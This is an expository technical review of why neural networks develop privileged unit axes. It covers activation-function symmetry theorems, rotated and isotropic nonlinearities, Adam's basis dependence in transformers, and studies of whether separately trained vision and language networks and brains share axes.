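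No affine map can convert one response into the other. An affine map stretches, turns and shifts a response in the same way everywhere, so it can't move a kink. An invertible affine map can't remove a kink either, because it never turns a nonzero change of slope into zero. The rotated networks are therefore not weakly aligned at the next layer, even though they are at the first.

The general proof goes in the other direction, starting from two networks that are weakly aligned at both layers. Their kinks must coincide. In A, unit j produces a kink wherever its pre-activation is zero, which is a flat surface in the layer's space, so some unit i in B must have its zero surface in the same place. Two affine functions with the same zero surface are multiples of each other, so unit i's pre-activation is a constant times unit j's. The constant can be negative, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) have their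 kinks at the same point.

A unit counts as used only if the task's inputs put its pre-activation on both sides of zero, the next layer gives it a nonzero weight, and its zero surface does not coincide with that of another unit. A unit whose pre-activation is always positive acts linearly and leaves no kink. This happened in Elhage and colleagues' first ReLU model when they allowed a bias, so the theorem would guarantee nothing there despite the ReLU.

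### How many axes must match

Let d be the number of units in A's layer. Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can reach a given level of error. They treat m as a measure of how hard the task is. If A reaches that level, it must use at least m units, and the theorem matches each of them to a different unit in B. This gives

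AxisAlign ≥ m/d

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units that have an exact match. If a task forces a layer of 512 units to use at least 128 of them, m/d is 128/512, so at least a quarter of the units must match. The bound is conservative, because m is the minimum for any solution. If A happens to use 400 of its units, the theorem matches all 400.

Yamins and Nayebi summarise the result as "hard tasks cause privileged axes". By "privileged" they mean axes that two networks share. In Elhage and colleagues' sense, the activation function privileges the unit axes whatever the task. A hard task increases the number of axes the network needs, and so the number that a second network must reproduce to agree with the first at both layers.

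They also prove a version for softplus, a smooth approximation to the ReLU. The proof identifies each unit by how its response curves, and matching units must be equal because softplus allows no rescaling. They only sketch how a proof might go for tanh and GELU. The ReLU argument applies to convolutional layers before pooling, but there it treats each channel at each position as a separate axis. Extending it to whole channels, which Network Dissection counts, would need some further work.

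### How demanding the assumptions are

The exact theorem requires perfect weak alignment at two layers, which real networks almost never have. The softened version allows errors. Let ω₁ be the typical error of the affine map at the earlier layer, ω₂ the error at the next layer and ‖W‖ the size of B's weights between them. A unit now counts as matched if its similarity to a unit in B is at least θ, a threshold below 1. Then

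AxisAlign(θ) ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

The constant κ depends on θ and the family of networks. In the example with 512 units, if ‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂ is 8κ, the subtracted term is 64/512 and the guarantee falls from a quarter to an eighth. At a little over 11κ, the guarantee disappears.

These multiples are hypothetical, because Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate κ for any architecture. They prove only that κ is greater than zero, by arguing that a sequence of badly matched pairs of networks with shrinking errors would have to approach a pair that violates the exact theorem. This argument also requires the units to remain used in the limit. The softened theorem therefore establishes that axes must match once the errors are small enough, but it doesn't establish how small, so it can't yet predict how closely two trained networks will match.

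The value of m is also unknown for real networks. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that training uses the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect at best, since a network may benefit from extra units without needing most of them to reach a given error. They propose estimating m by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

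The theorem takes the weak alignment as given, so Yamins and Nayebi add the zippering theorems to explain where it might come from. If two networks are weakly aligned at one late layer and their layers contain no redundant units, the earlier layers must also align unit by unit, except for a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weights. However, training doesn't choose weights at random, and they leave open whether it might favour these exceptions. The requirement that there be no redundant units is probably the stricter condition, because large networks often have units that do nearly the same thing.

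The evidence on separately trained networks is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports above-chance agreement between their unit axes, while Brown and colleagues found no unique basis. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which would predict partial agreement if the networks were only roughly aligned or used only some of their units.

### Privileged axes without human concepts

None of these arguments implies that a unit axis corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The symmetry proof does not depend on images, labels or the values of the weights. An AlexNet with random weights therefore has the same privileged axes as a trained one, although it has learned no concepts.

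Yamins and Nayebi's theorem involves a task, but it concerns where units bend, not what they respond to. The InceptionV1 unit that mixes cats with cars can have as sharp a kink as a unit that responds only to dogs. If a second network were weakly aligned with the first at both layers, it would have to contain the same mixture. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly even if every unit were polysemantic.

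Elhage and colleagues' experiments come closest to linking axes with meaning, because their features line up with single units under some conditions. But the researchers chose the features in advance and made each one a separate number in the input. In a photograph, no separate number stands for "dog" or "lamp", and the features useful to a classifier may have no name. Godfrey and colleagues therefore present the link between symmetry and interpretable units as speculation, which they test by running Network Dissection on networks with and without a ReLU at the layer's output.

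## Changing the activation function, and layers that have none

According to the symmetry argument, a layer's special axes come from its activation function, not from the units themselves. A function that acted separately along some other set of axes should make those axes special instead, and a nonlinear function that treated all directions alike should make none special. George Bird tested both predictions on small networks in 2025. Vision transformers provide a different test. Their layers have no activation function at the output, but some of them still have specialised units.

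### Moving the special directions

An ordinary tanh layer squashes each unit's value into the range from −1 to 1. As a function of the whole vector x, it takes the component of x along each unit axis eᵢ, applies tanh to it, and adds the results back together along the same axes:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · eᵢ) eᵢ

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird applied the activation function along another set of perpendicular directions bᵢ instead of the unit axes. The function is as nonlinear as before, but its special directions no longer line up with the units. Suppose a layer has two units and the new directions are the unit axes turned by 45 degrees. Ordinary tanh turns the input (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). The rotated tanh splits the same input into two components of 0.71, squashes each to 0.61, and recombines them into (0.86, 0). The outputs of ordinary tanh lie within a square whose sides are parallel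 to the unit axes, and the rotation turns this square by 45 degrees.

The number of special directions can change too. Bird spread m directions as evenly as possible through a space of n dimensions, and let only those on the same side as the input contribute to the output. A rotated tanh has m = 2n, because each axis has a positive and a negative direction. With m = n + 1, the directions point to the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. With more than 2n directions, neighbouring ones interfere, so Bird added a correction that keeps the function close to tanh along each direction.

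### Counting activations inside a rotating cone

The method sweeps a cone through a layer's space, like a spotlight through a dusty room, and counts the activations inside it. Each image gives one activation vector. The method scales every vector to length one, so that only its direction matters, and then picks two special directions, which span a plane through the origin. The cone starts out centred on the first direction and turns through this plane until it has completed a full circle. At each angle θ, the method records the share of activations inside the cone:

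f(θ) = (number of activations with d · s(θ) ≥ ε) / (number of all activations)

Here d is a scaled activation vector and s(θ) is the direction the cone points. The threshold ε is the cosine of the angle between the cone's centre and its edge. Bird mostly used 0.9, which gives an angle of about 26 degrees, and widened the cone to 37 or 53 degrees when the narrow cone found nothing. The method repeats the sweep for all pairs of special directions and averages the curves.

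If the special directions are perpendicular axes, activations that cluster around them produce a peak every 90 degrees. Bird obtained a reference curve by running the same count on the special directions themselves. Evenly scattered activations would give a flat curve close to zero, because a cone of 26 degrees in a 24-dimensional space covers less than a billionth of all directions.

### Activations follow the moved directions

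Bird chose networks in which little besides the activation function could favour particular axes. They were autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image, because a classifier's one output per class would bring in special axes of its own. The networks had no normalization layers and started from normally distributed weights. They learned by gradient descent with momentum, because most adaptive optimizers favour the unit axes. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR, and the compressed layer had 10 or 24 units in the reported results. In the smaller networks, no activation function came before this layer, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights rather than from direct squashing of the activations.

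In an MNIST network with 24 units and 48 special directions, the curve was close to zero before training. After training, it rose and fell with the reference curve. In the most important control, Bird swept the cone through planes of random directions, unit axes and special directions in a trained network with 10 units and 20 special directions. Only the special directions gave a clear signal. The unit axes produced one small peak, which Bird attributed either to a unit plane happening to lie close to a special one or to a few stray activations. This is good evidence that the activations in these networks gather around the axes of the activation function, and that they gather around unit axes in ordinary networks because designers apply the function along those axes.

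However, the activations did not always lie on the special directions. In networks with n + 1 directions, they consistently gathered between the directions when the network was small and on them when it was larger. Networks with more than 2n directions also varied. One with 10 units and 40 directions had activations on the special directions, while one with 24 units and 96 directions had them in between, where only the 53-degree cone detected them. So the activation function determined the directions around which activations were arranged, but not whether they gathered on those directions or between them.

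Clustering also does not show that a direction stands for a concept. In some planes, the curve for a trained network varied by about 90% of the dataset, and a direction that nearly all images share can distinguish them only by how strongly they activate it. Bird looked for meaning in a separate test, using a few hand-picked planes of a larger CIFAR network. One special direction had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interpreted this as a contrast between woodland scenes and sky and water, although trucks also scored high. Bird calls these interpretations preliminary and suggests a proper test with Broden, the labelled dataset behind Network Dissection.

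### A nonlinearity that favours no direction

If activations follow the special directions, removing those directions should remove the alignment. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that shortens the whole vector without turning it:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Ordinary tanh and the new function, called isotropic tanh, are identical along a unit axis, where both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ elsewhere, and ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) while isotropic tanh turns it into (0.63, 0.63). Applying any rotation before isotropic tanh gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Later weights can therefore undo the rotation, so the function gives the layer no privileged basis. This does not contradict Godfrey and colleagues' theorem, which covers only functions that act on each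 unit separately.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each activation function and kept everything else the same. In the main comparison, the compressed layer had 18 units and training lasted 125 epochs. To see how the activations were arranged, Bird took every plane spanned by two unit axes, kept the activations within 41 degrees of it, and overlaid the projections from all planes in a single density plot.

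With ordinary tanh, the activations condensed into narrow beams. In most networks these lay along the unit axes, but in one they all lay on the diagonals between axes. With isotropic tanh, the activations remained a smooth cloud. About 2,000 projected activations fell near the planes in the isotropic networks, compared with about 200,000 in the fully trained tanh networks.

That hundredfold difference in counts overstates the difference in the number of images. With 18 units, an activation that lies along one axis is close to all 17 planes that contain this axis, so the method counts it 17 times. The count of 200,000 could therefore come from as few as 12,000 images, a quarter of the CIFAR training set. The isotropic count represents at most 2,000 images, so the difference in images is at least about sixfold.

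Bird found the same contrast between leaky ReLU and a rotation-symmetric version of it. Leaky ReLU does not flatten out for large inputs as tanh does, so flattening cannot be the cause. Deeper isotropic networks also formed some clusters, but at arbitrary angles to the unit axes. Evidently the data can produce clusters even when the activation function does not cause them, but a function that acts on each unit separately influences where they lie.

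The evidence is mostly visual, since Bird does not give a numerical measure of alignment. The pictures also contain an artefact, because each unit axis belongs to many planes and chance fluctuations along it add up instead of averaging out. When Bird applied the method to random normal data, faint patches appeared along the chosen axes. They were much weaker than the beams in the tanh networks, but they make faint patterns in the isotropic networks hard to interpret. Isotropic networks reconstructed images with less error in most comparisons, so aligned activations were not necessary for good performance, at least on this task.

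Neither study tested large image classifiers. All their networks were fully connected autoencoders, and the comparison with isotropic functions stopped at 32 units because the activations became too thinly spread to plot. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) tests classification, using a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It compares weights instead of concepts, and finds that isotropic networks amplify some directions much more than others, while ordinary tanh networks scale most directions similarly. For convolutional networks, Bird only speculates that a function with rotational symmetry across channels would let channels rotate into one another, which might replace single-channel detectors with meanings spread over several channels. None of these papers tests this directly by training an AlexNet with such a function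 and counting its unique detectors.

### Specialised units without an output nonlinearity

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. Activation functions act inside the layers, but a weight matrix mixes their outputs before the addition, so none acts on the coordinates of the stream itself. The surrounding matrices can undo any rotation of the stream, so the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect special units there.

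Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used brain recordings to look for such units. They analysed one person's data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI (fMRI) responses of people looking at photographs. An fMRI scan measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels.

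They first fitted a regression that predicts each voxel's response from all the units of a layer. This gives each unit one coefficient per voxel, and the L2 norm of these coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares) indicates how much the unit contributes. They then fitted a second regression on only the p% of units with the largest norms, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the responses to images left out of the fit. Varying p gave a curve for each model. If a few units carry most of the information that predicts brain responses, the curve is already high at small p.

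They repeated the procedure after rotating the layer at random and after converting it to principal components. With all the axes included, the regression predicts equally well in every case. Differences appear only when a few axes have to do the work. Random rotations show how much concentration to expect by chance, while principal components are a demanding benchmark because they pack the most variation into the fewest axes. Robinson and Bonner combined the three curves into one score:

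specialisation = (units − random axes) / (principal components − random axes)

The score is 0 when units predict the voxels no better than randomly rotated axes and 1 when they match the principal components. If the top 5% of units predicted the voxels with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for random axes and 0.30 for principal components, the score at 5% would be 0.5.

The models were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two vision transformers (ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32), which differ in patch size. Only some models had specialised units, and having an activation function at the output did not distinguish them from the others. In some of the transformers, the units matched the principal components. Among ViTs with the same architecture, specialisation was stronger after self-supervised training or training to match images with captions than after supervised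 ImageNet classification. Training therefore matters as well as architecture, though this comparison alone doesn't show which aspect of the training objective makes the difference.

These findings come from a short study of one person's brain responses. A unit that helps predict voxels need not match a concept people have a word for, so the score cannot replace a count of concept detectors. The score could also be high because a few units have very large values, as has been seen in other transformers.

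A larger study of language models points the same way. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, examined 12 models, including several transformers, and predicted each voxel in people's language areas from the single unit that correlated with it best. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one fMRI experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These drops are small, but they occurred in all 12 models in both experiments. Rotation also weakened the match with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. The unit axes were still clearly worse than the best rotation the researchers could find by optimisation, so they call the axes only partially canonical.

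### How Adam depends on the axes

If a transformer's architecture does not favour the unit axes, its training procedure might. The leading candidate is Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones.

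At the first step, each running average contains only one gradient, so Adam's division leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. If two weights have gradient (3, 4), Adam computes 3/√9 = 1 and 4/√16 = 1, so the step is (1, 1) before Adam multiplies it by the negative learning rate.

If we describe the same two weights along rotated axes, with the first axis pointing in the gradient's direction, (0.6, 0.8), the gradient becomes (5, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adam now moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes.

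| Optimizer | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes | The rotated step, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether or not the weight coordinates are rotated, a property called rotation equivariance. Adam's steps in the two cases differ by about 8 degrees, although the error and the starting point are identical. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that gradient descent is equivariant under all rotations, while Adam is equivariant only under reorderings of the weights.

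Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient coordinate, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't change how Adam behaves, and these are exactly the orthogonal changes of axes that commute with tanh. Singh also proves a result that closely parallels the one for activation functions. If an optimizer applies the same fixed function to every entry of the gradient, its steps rotate with the axes only if that function is linear.

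Singh tested this in a transformer by making copies that computed the same function but had rotated internal axes in their attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. After one step of Adam, the copies were about 10,000 times further apart than copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the matrices that determine attention were 56% apart. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights, the copies remained indistinguishable. This shows that the axis dependence comes from scaling each weight separately, and that an optimizer can adapt its step size without depending on the axes.

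Adam scales the update to each weight separately. Each weight in a layer's output matrix belongs to one output unit, so this scaling treats the unit axes differently from rotated ones. It is less clear why features would then gather along those axes, and Caples and Neuhaus (2024) list the exact mechanism as an open question in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*.

### Experiments with Adam in language models

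The evidence against Adam began with the observation that, in large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream had values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would spread over all coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out so strongly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values.

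They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers has more extreme values. If features have random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In the trained model the kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

They then tested two other possible causes. Layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector, depends slightly on the unit axes, but the extreme values remained when they replaced it with a rotation-symmetric version. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic might also favour certain axes, but rotating all the trained model's matrices barely changed the model's error, so this explanation is unlikely, at least for the finished model.

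The most informative experiment placed a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers during training, so the stream and the layers' weights used different axes. Kurtosis fell to about 3 along the stream's axes but stayed high along the weights' axes. When each connection had its own random rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared along the weights' axes too. Kurtosis therefore depends on the axes in which training updates the weights, and it becomes large only when many layers share them. Both rotated models learned as well as the original, so the special axes appear to be a side effect of training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected the Adam optimizer because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but they did not test another optimizer and called the conclusion provisional.

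Caples and Neuhaus did that test in 2024 by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The two models reached the same error, though Adam needed about a sixteenth as many steps. This is strong evidence that the optimizer causes extreme coordinates in this model, but changing the optimizer also changes many other things about training.

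OrthoAdam, the optimizer in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), keeps Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the axes in which it computes its averages, by rotating the gradients first. It sharply reduced kurtosis in transformers and practically eliminated the extreme values. Together with the rotation experiments, this result makes Adam's per-weight averages the best-supported cause of the effect in language models.

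Adam is a less certain explanation for the specialised units in vision transformers. Robinson and Bonner think weight-by-weight optimization is the leading explanation, but they did not compare optimizers. Because researchers usually train vision transformers with Adam or a close variant whatever the objective, Adam alone probably does not explain why supervised ImageNet training produced less specialisation than other training of the same architecture. It could still explain why units can become specialised without an output nonlinearity. In addition, the language model experiments measured extreme values, and a coordinate can have extreme values without representing a single concept.

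### Is the nonlinearity sufficient or necessary?

An activation function that acts on each unit separately is enough to make single units special in the strict sense of a privileged basis, whatever the weights. It isn't necessary, because Adam also treats the unit axes differently from rotated ones, even in layers without an activation function. Not every nonlinearity is enough, since isotropic tanh favours no axes.

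Applying an activation function to each unit separately does not guarantee that activations will gather on the unit axes. They did in most of Bird's autoencoders, but in one tanh network they gathered on the diagonals instead. Units can also become specialised without such a function, if the results for ViTs and language models hold up.

Least is known about how the activation function affects units' alignment with human concepts. The nonlinearity is not sufficient for this alignment, since even an untrained AlexNet has a nonlinearity. Whether it is necessary in vision networks is still open. The decline that de Varda and colleagues found for linguistic features suggests that some alignment with nameable properties can arise without it, but that result is for language, and Robinson and Bonner measured brain responses rather than concepts.

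The cause may also differ between networks. AlexNet is normally trained using gradient descent with momentum, which favours no axes, so Adam is unlikely to be responsible for the concept detectors in conv5. The ReLU is a much more plausible cause there, whereas the optimizer is the more plausible cause in a transformer's residual stream.

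## Whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes

The number of concept detectors found in a layer depends on which human concepts are on the list. Comparing two networks with each other requires no list. Suppose we train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, and both networks end up storing the same information. If nothing favoured the unit axes, the second network would store it along an arbitrary rotation of the first network's axes, so randomly rotating the first network's axes would not, on average, change how well its units match the second's. If rotation makes the match worse, the two sets of unit axes must have had something in common.

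In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams call these two possibilities the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the convergent basis hypothesis. Convergence means only that the same axes recur, and de Varda and colleagues point out that whether an axis corresponds to something interpretable is a separate question. Finding no shared axes would also be ambiguous. A ReLU layer has a privileged basis whatever its weights, so two networks could have no axes in common even though the unit axes matter within each of them.

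Many common measures of similarity between networks cannot detect whether they share axes. Representational similarity analysis, for example, compares networks by how alike each one's responses to different images are, which does not change when the responses are rotated. Networks can therefore have a lot in common without sharing axes. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) reduced the object similarities of 162 vision models to a small set of non-negative dimensions and found that some recur in many models. These were easier to interpret than dimensions specific to one model. But because the method starts from similarities between objects, a shared dimension could be spread over hundreds of units in each model.

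### Finding each unit's counterpart

A layer's units have no meaningful order, so a unit that responds to dogs might be number 12 in one network and number 200 in another. Comparing two networks first requires finding each unit's counterpart. Researchers show both networks the same images, record how strongly each unit responds to each image, and correlate every unit of one network with every unit of the other. The simplest method pairs each unit with its best-correlated partner and averages the correlations of these pairs.

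Choosing the best match from many candidates inflates the score. With 100 images, two unrelated units typically correlate at about 0.1 in absolute value by chance, and the best of 512 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.3. De Varda and colleagues therefore use a procedure, which they credit to Khosla and colleagues, that picks partners on one set of stimuli and computes the correlations on another, where chance matches average out to zero. The procedure also counts a strong negative correlation as a match and flips its sign before scoring.

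Best-partner matching also favours wide layers, because units in the wide layer without a partner don't lower the score. *Soft Matching Distance* illustrates this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, three that match X's and three that match Y's. Best-partner matching from X to Z and from Y to Z gives a perfect score of 1 both times, even though half of Z's units have no partner in each case.

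Soft matching avoids this by giving every unit a fixed budget. A unit in a layer of Nₓ units has 1/Nₓ to distribute, and a unit in a layer of Nᵧ units must receive exactly 1/Nᵧ. The score is the highest total correlation that any such distribution P can achieve:

s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ · r(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here r(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other. In the example, each unit of X has 1/3 to distribute, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 goes to an unrelated unit and adds nothing to the total. The similarity between X and Z is therefore 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. When the layers have the same width, the best distribution is an ordinary one-to-one pairing.

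The two-unit layer with a dog unit and a car unit shows how rotation affects the agreement score. Suppose a third of the images show a dog, a third show a car, and the rest show neither. Two networks with this layer score 1. If we rotate the layer in one of them by 45 degrees, its axes become "dog or car" and "car minus dog". The best pairing matches the dog unit with the first axis (correlation 0.50) and the car unit with the second (0.87), so the score falls to 0.68. It stays well above zero because each rotated axis still overlaps with the original units. A random rotation doesn't bring agreement down to zero in real layers either, so the agreement score alone cannot show whether the unit axes are special.

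Researchers therefore apply the graded rotation Q^α, which Bau and colleagues used to test concept alignment in conv5, to one of the two networks and compute the score at each α. De Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation that gives the highest score. They start from the native basis and improve the rotation by gradient descent, using a separate set of stimuli to decide when to stop. The result estimates the best match that any set of perpendicular axes could achieve, though the search may miss a better one. The native axes are arbitrary if they score no better than randomly rotated ones, and by this estimate they are the best possible if they score as well as the optimized ones.

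### Agreement in vision networks

Khosla and Williams applied the graded rotation to several pairs of networks. One pair was two copies of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs after starting from different random weights. Their agreement was significantly higher in the native basis than after a random rotation, and it fell gradually as α increased. The result held for an early and a late convolutional layer. It also held between two different architectures, ResNet-20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10.

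The agreement between architectures is the most informative of these results, because it makes the match unlikely to depend on some detail of ResNet-20. Khosla and Williams describe the bases as similar but obviously not identical. An average score doesn't show how the agreement is distributed, since a few nearly identical pairs could give the same score as a slight resemblance among all units.

The effect is easiest to see in the first layer, where the weights look like small image patches. In a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters, many are clear edge detectors. After a random rotation of the weights, which is equivalent to rotating the layer's pre-activations, hardly any trace of the edge detectors remains. Deeper layers are harder to inspect this way, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no meaning they can identify. Matching can therefore test many units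 that a count of concept detectors would leave out.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the test to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and published the full study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Using several kinds of brain recordings and convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds, they found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks for the same sense. Faces and food have no biological importance for a network trained only on photographs. If its axes still match those of the visual cortex, the biological importance of these categories can't fully explain why the cortex has those axes.

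Khosla and colleagues also claim that the native axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to the units that read the layer, and better generalization under biologically realistic constraints. In the dog-and-car layer, a patch of dog activates one unit in the native basis and two after the rotation, and a later unit that responds to dogs needs one connection instead of two. In a layer of 256 units, a random rotation would raise both numbers from one to roughly 256. The 2025 abstract does not quantify the reductions in activity or wiring.

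These savings would matter to a brain, which uses energy for every spike and connection, but they don't explain why artificial networks converge on the same axes. Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, depends on the sum of their squares, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The dog readout has weights (1, 0) in the native basis and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated one, and the squares add up to 1 in both. The savings are better understood as a consequence of sparse axes, whatever causes those axes.

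### How strong the effect is

Language models provide a contrast. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a small language model, with other models on 627 sentences. The correlation between matched units averaged 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is small but very unlikely to be chance, since it was positive for all 12 pairs. An optimized rotation did much better than the native basis for every model.

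In convolutional networks and the brain's perceptual areas, by contrast, the native basis comes much closer to the optimum, according to de Varda and colleagues' account of the 2026 study. The unit axes of vision networks are therefore better than random axes and capture a large part of the agreement that the best choice of axes could achieve.

The contrast between vision and language networks may come from activation functions rather than from the type of data. De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates, whereas convolutional layers usually apply a ReLU to each unit. For this reason, the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, which predicts matching units in networks that solve the same hard task, does not apply to the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest another explanation, that language requires the same units to serve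 many purposes at once. Testing a vision transformer's residual stream with the same procedure would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The case against a unique basis

Brown and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and a different order of training images, at widths from 1 to 32 times the standard. They matched units one to one between the two networks and averaged the correlation between matched units over all layers.

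They expected that if the networks were converging on one basis, agreement would improve with width. In an infinitely wide network, the randomness of the starting weights averages out, so any two networks would be identical except for the order of their units. But in their experiments, the correlation hardly changed with width and remained far from 1.

Averaging the weights of two wide networks overstates how similar their units are, because much of the result comes from wide networks tolerating noise in their weights. Earlier research had seemed to show that wide networks converge. If you reorder the units of one network to match another and then average their weights, the averaged network works almost as well as the originals when the networks are wide enough. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the extra error fell below 2%. But Brown and colleagues found that the extra error also shrinks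 with width if you don't reorder the units, and even if you average a trained network with a random one.

Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks agreed more closely than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. They take this as evidence against convergence.

### How both findings can hold

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as convergence. Brown and colleagues asked whether networks reach the same basis, and Khosla and Williams asked whether they come closer to one than chance would predict. Suppose two layers of 64 units share 32 units, with correlations of 0.9, while the other 32 pairs reach only 0.3. The average correlation is 0.6, so the networks have not reached the same basis. But if a random rotation lowers every correlation to 0.3, the average halves, which is clear evidence that the networks are closer to a shared basis than chance would predict.

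This also fits the rotation experiment by Brown and colleagues. A network needs a suitable basis but not one particular basis, and different suitable bases can share some axes.

The surprising result for untrained networks depends on the choice of baseline. The following numbers are invented, but they would reproduce both findings:

| Pair of networks | Agreement in the native basis | Agreement after a random rotation |
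|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Brown and colleagues compared the two numbers in the native column and found that agreement fell with training. Khosla and Williams compared the two numbers for trained networks and found that agreement depended on the axes. Untrained networks could agree for reasons that have little to do with unit axes. Each unit in an untrained layer is a random mixture of the layer below, so many units probably respond to the same broad properties, such as brightness, and a wide layer has many units among which to find a close match.

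Language models provide some evidence that training makes agreement more dependent on the axes. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The native basis had an average advantage over a random rotation of 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 after training. The equivalent experiment for vision would be to rotate untrained ResNets, where the ReLU might already give the native axes some advantage.

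### Fixing the basis early

Brown and colleagues also found a way to increase the agreement between networks. They trained a network A, copied its first few blocks into a new network B, froze those blocks, and trained the rest of B from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks raised the agreement significantly, both in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This also made it easier to attach the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other without a translation layer between them.

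The networks in this experiment all have a residual stream, a running sum that later blocks read from and write to, so those blocks plausibly adapt to whatever axes the early blocks set up. This suggests that the early blocks determine which of the equally good bases a network uses, and that different random starting weights are enough to give two runs different bases.

However, the running sum also carries the output of the frozen blocks forward. The later layers of A and B therefore share this copied signal, which would raise their agreement even if the separately trained blocks had learned nothing similar. Comparing only what each later block adds to the sum would give a cleaner measure.

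### Training networks to match or avoid a reference

All of this evidence comes from networks that learned their own axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) manipulated the axes directly. They hypothesized that certain axes help a network perform its task because activation functions and similar constraints break the symmetry between rotated versions of a layer.

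One study trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle CNNs to classify CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. The training objective combined the usual classification error with the soft-matching score between one layer of the network and the same layer of a reference network. Some networks were trained to maximize this score and others to minimize it. The statistics imply that each test used 20 networks, presumably ten of each kind.

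For every layer, the matching networks were more accurate than the avoiding ones (p < 0.0001), and the gap was larger for deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that privileged axes help performance under constraints such as nonlinear activation functions. The p-values are evidence that the gap is reliable but don't measure its size.

The extra training objective could produce this gap even if the axes had no effect on accuracy. The soft-matching score depends on the information in a layer as well as on its axes, so a network can lower the score by changing either one. In the two-unit example, the score falls to 0 if the axes turn by 90 degrees and become "car" and "minus dog", which loses no information. It also falls to 0 if the layer instead stores something unrelated to dogs and cars. The soft-matching term rewards both changes equally, but the second loses useful information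 if the reference is a good classifier. Training a network to match the reference, by contrast, guides which features it learns, much as a teacher network guides a student, and this could be especially helpful in a run of only 20 epochs.

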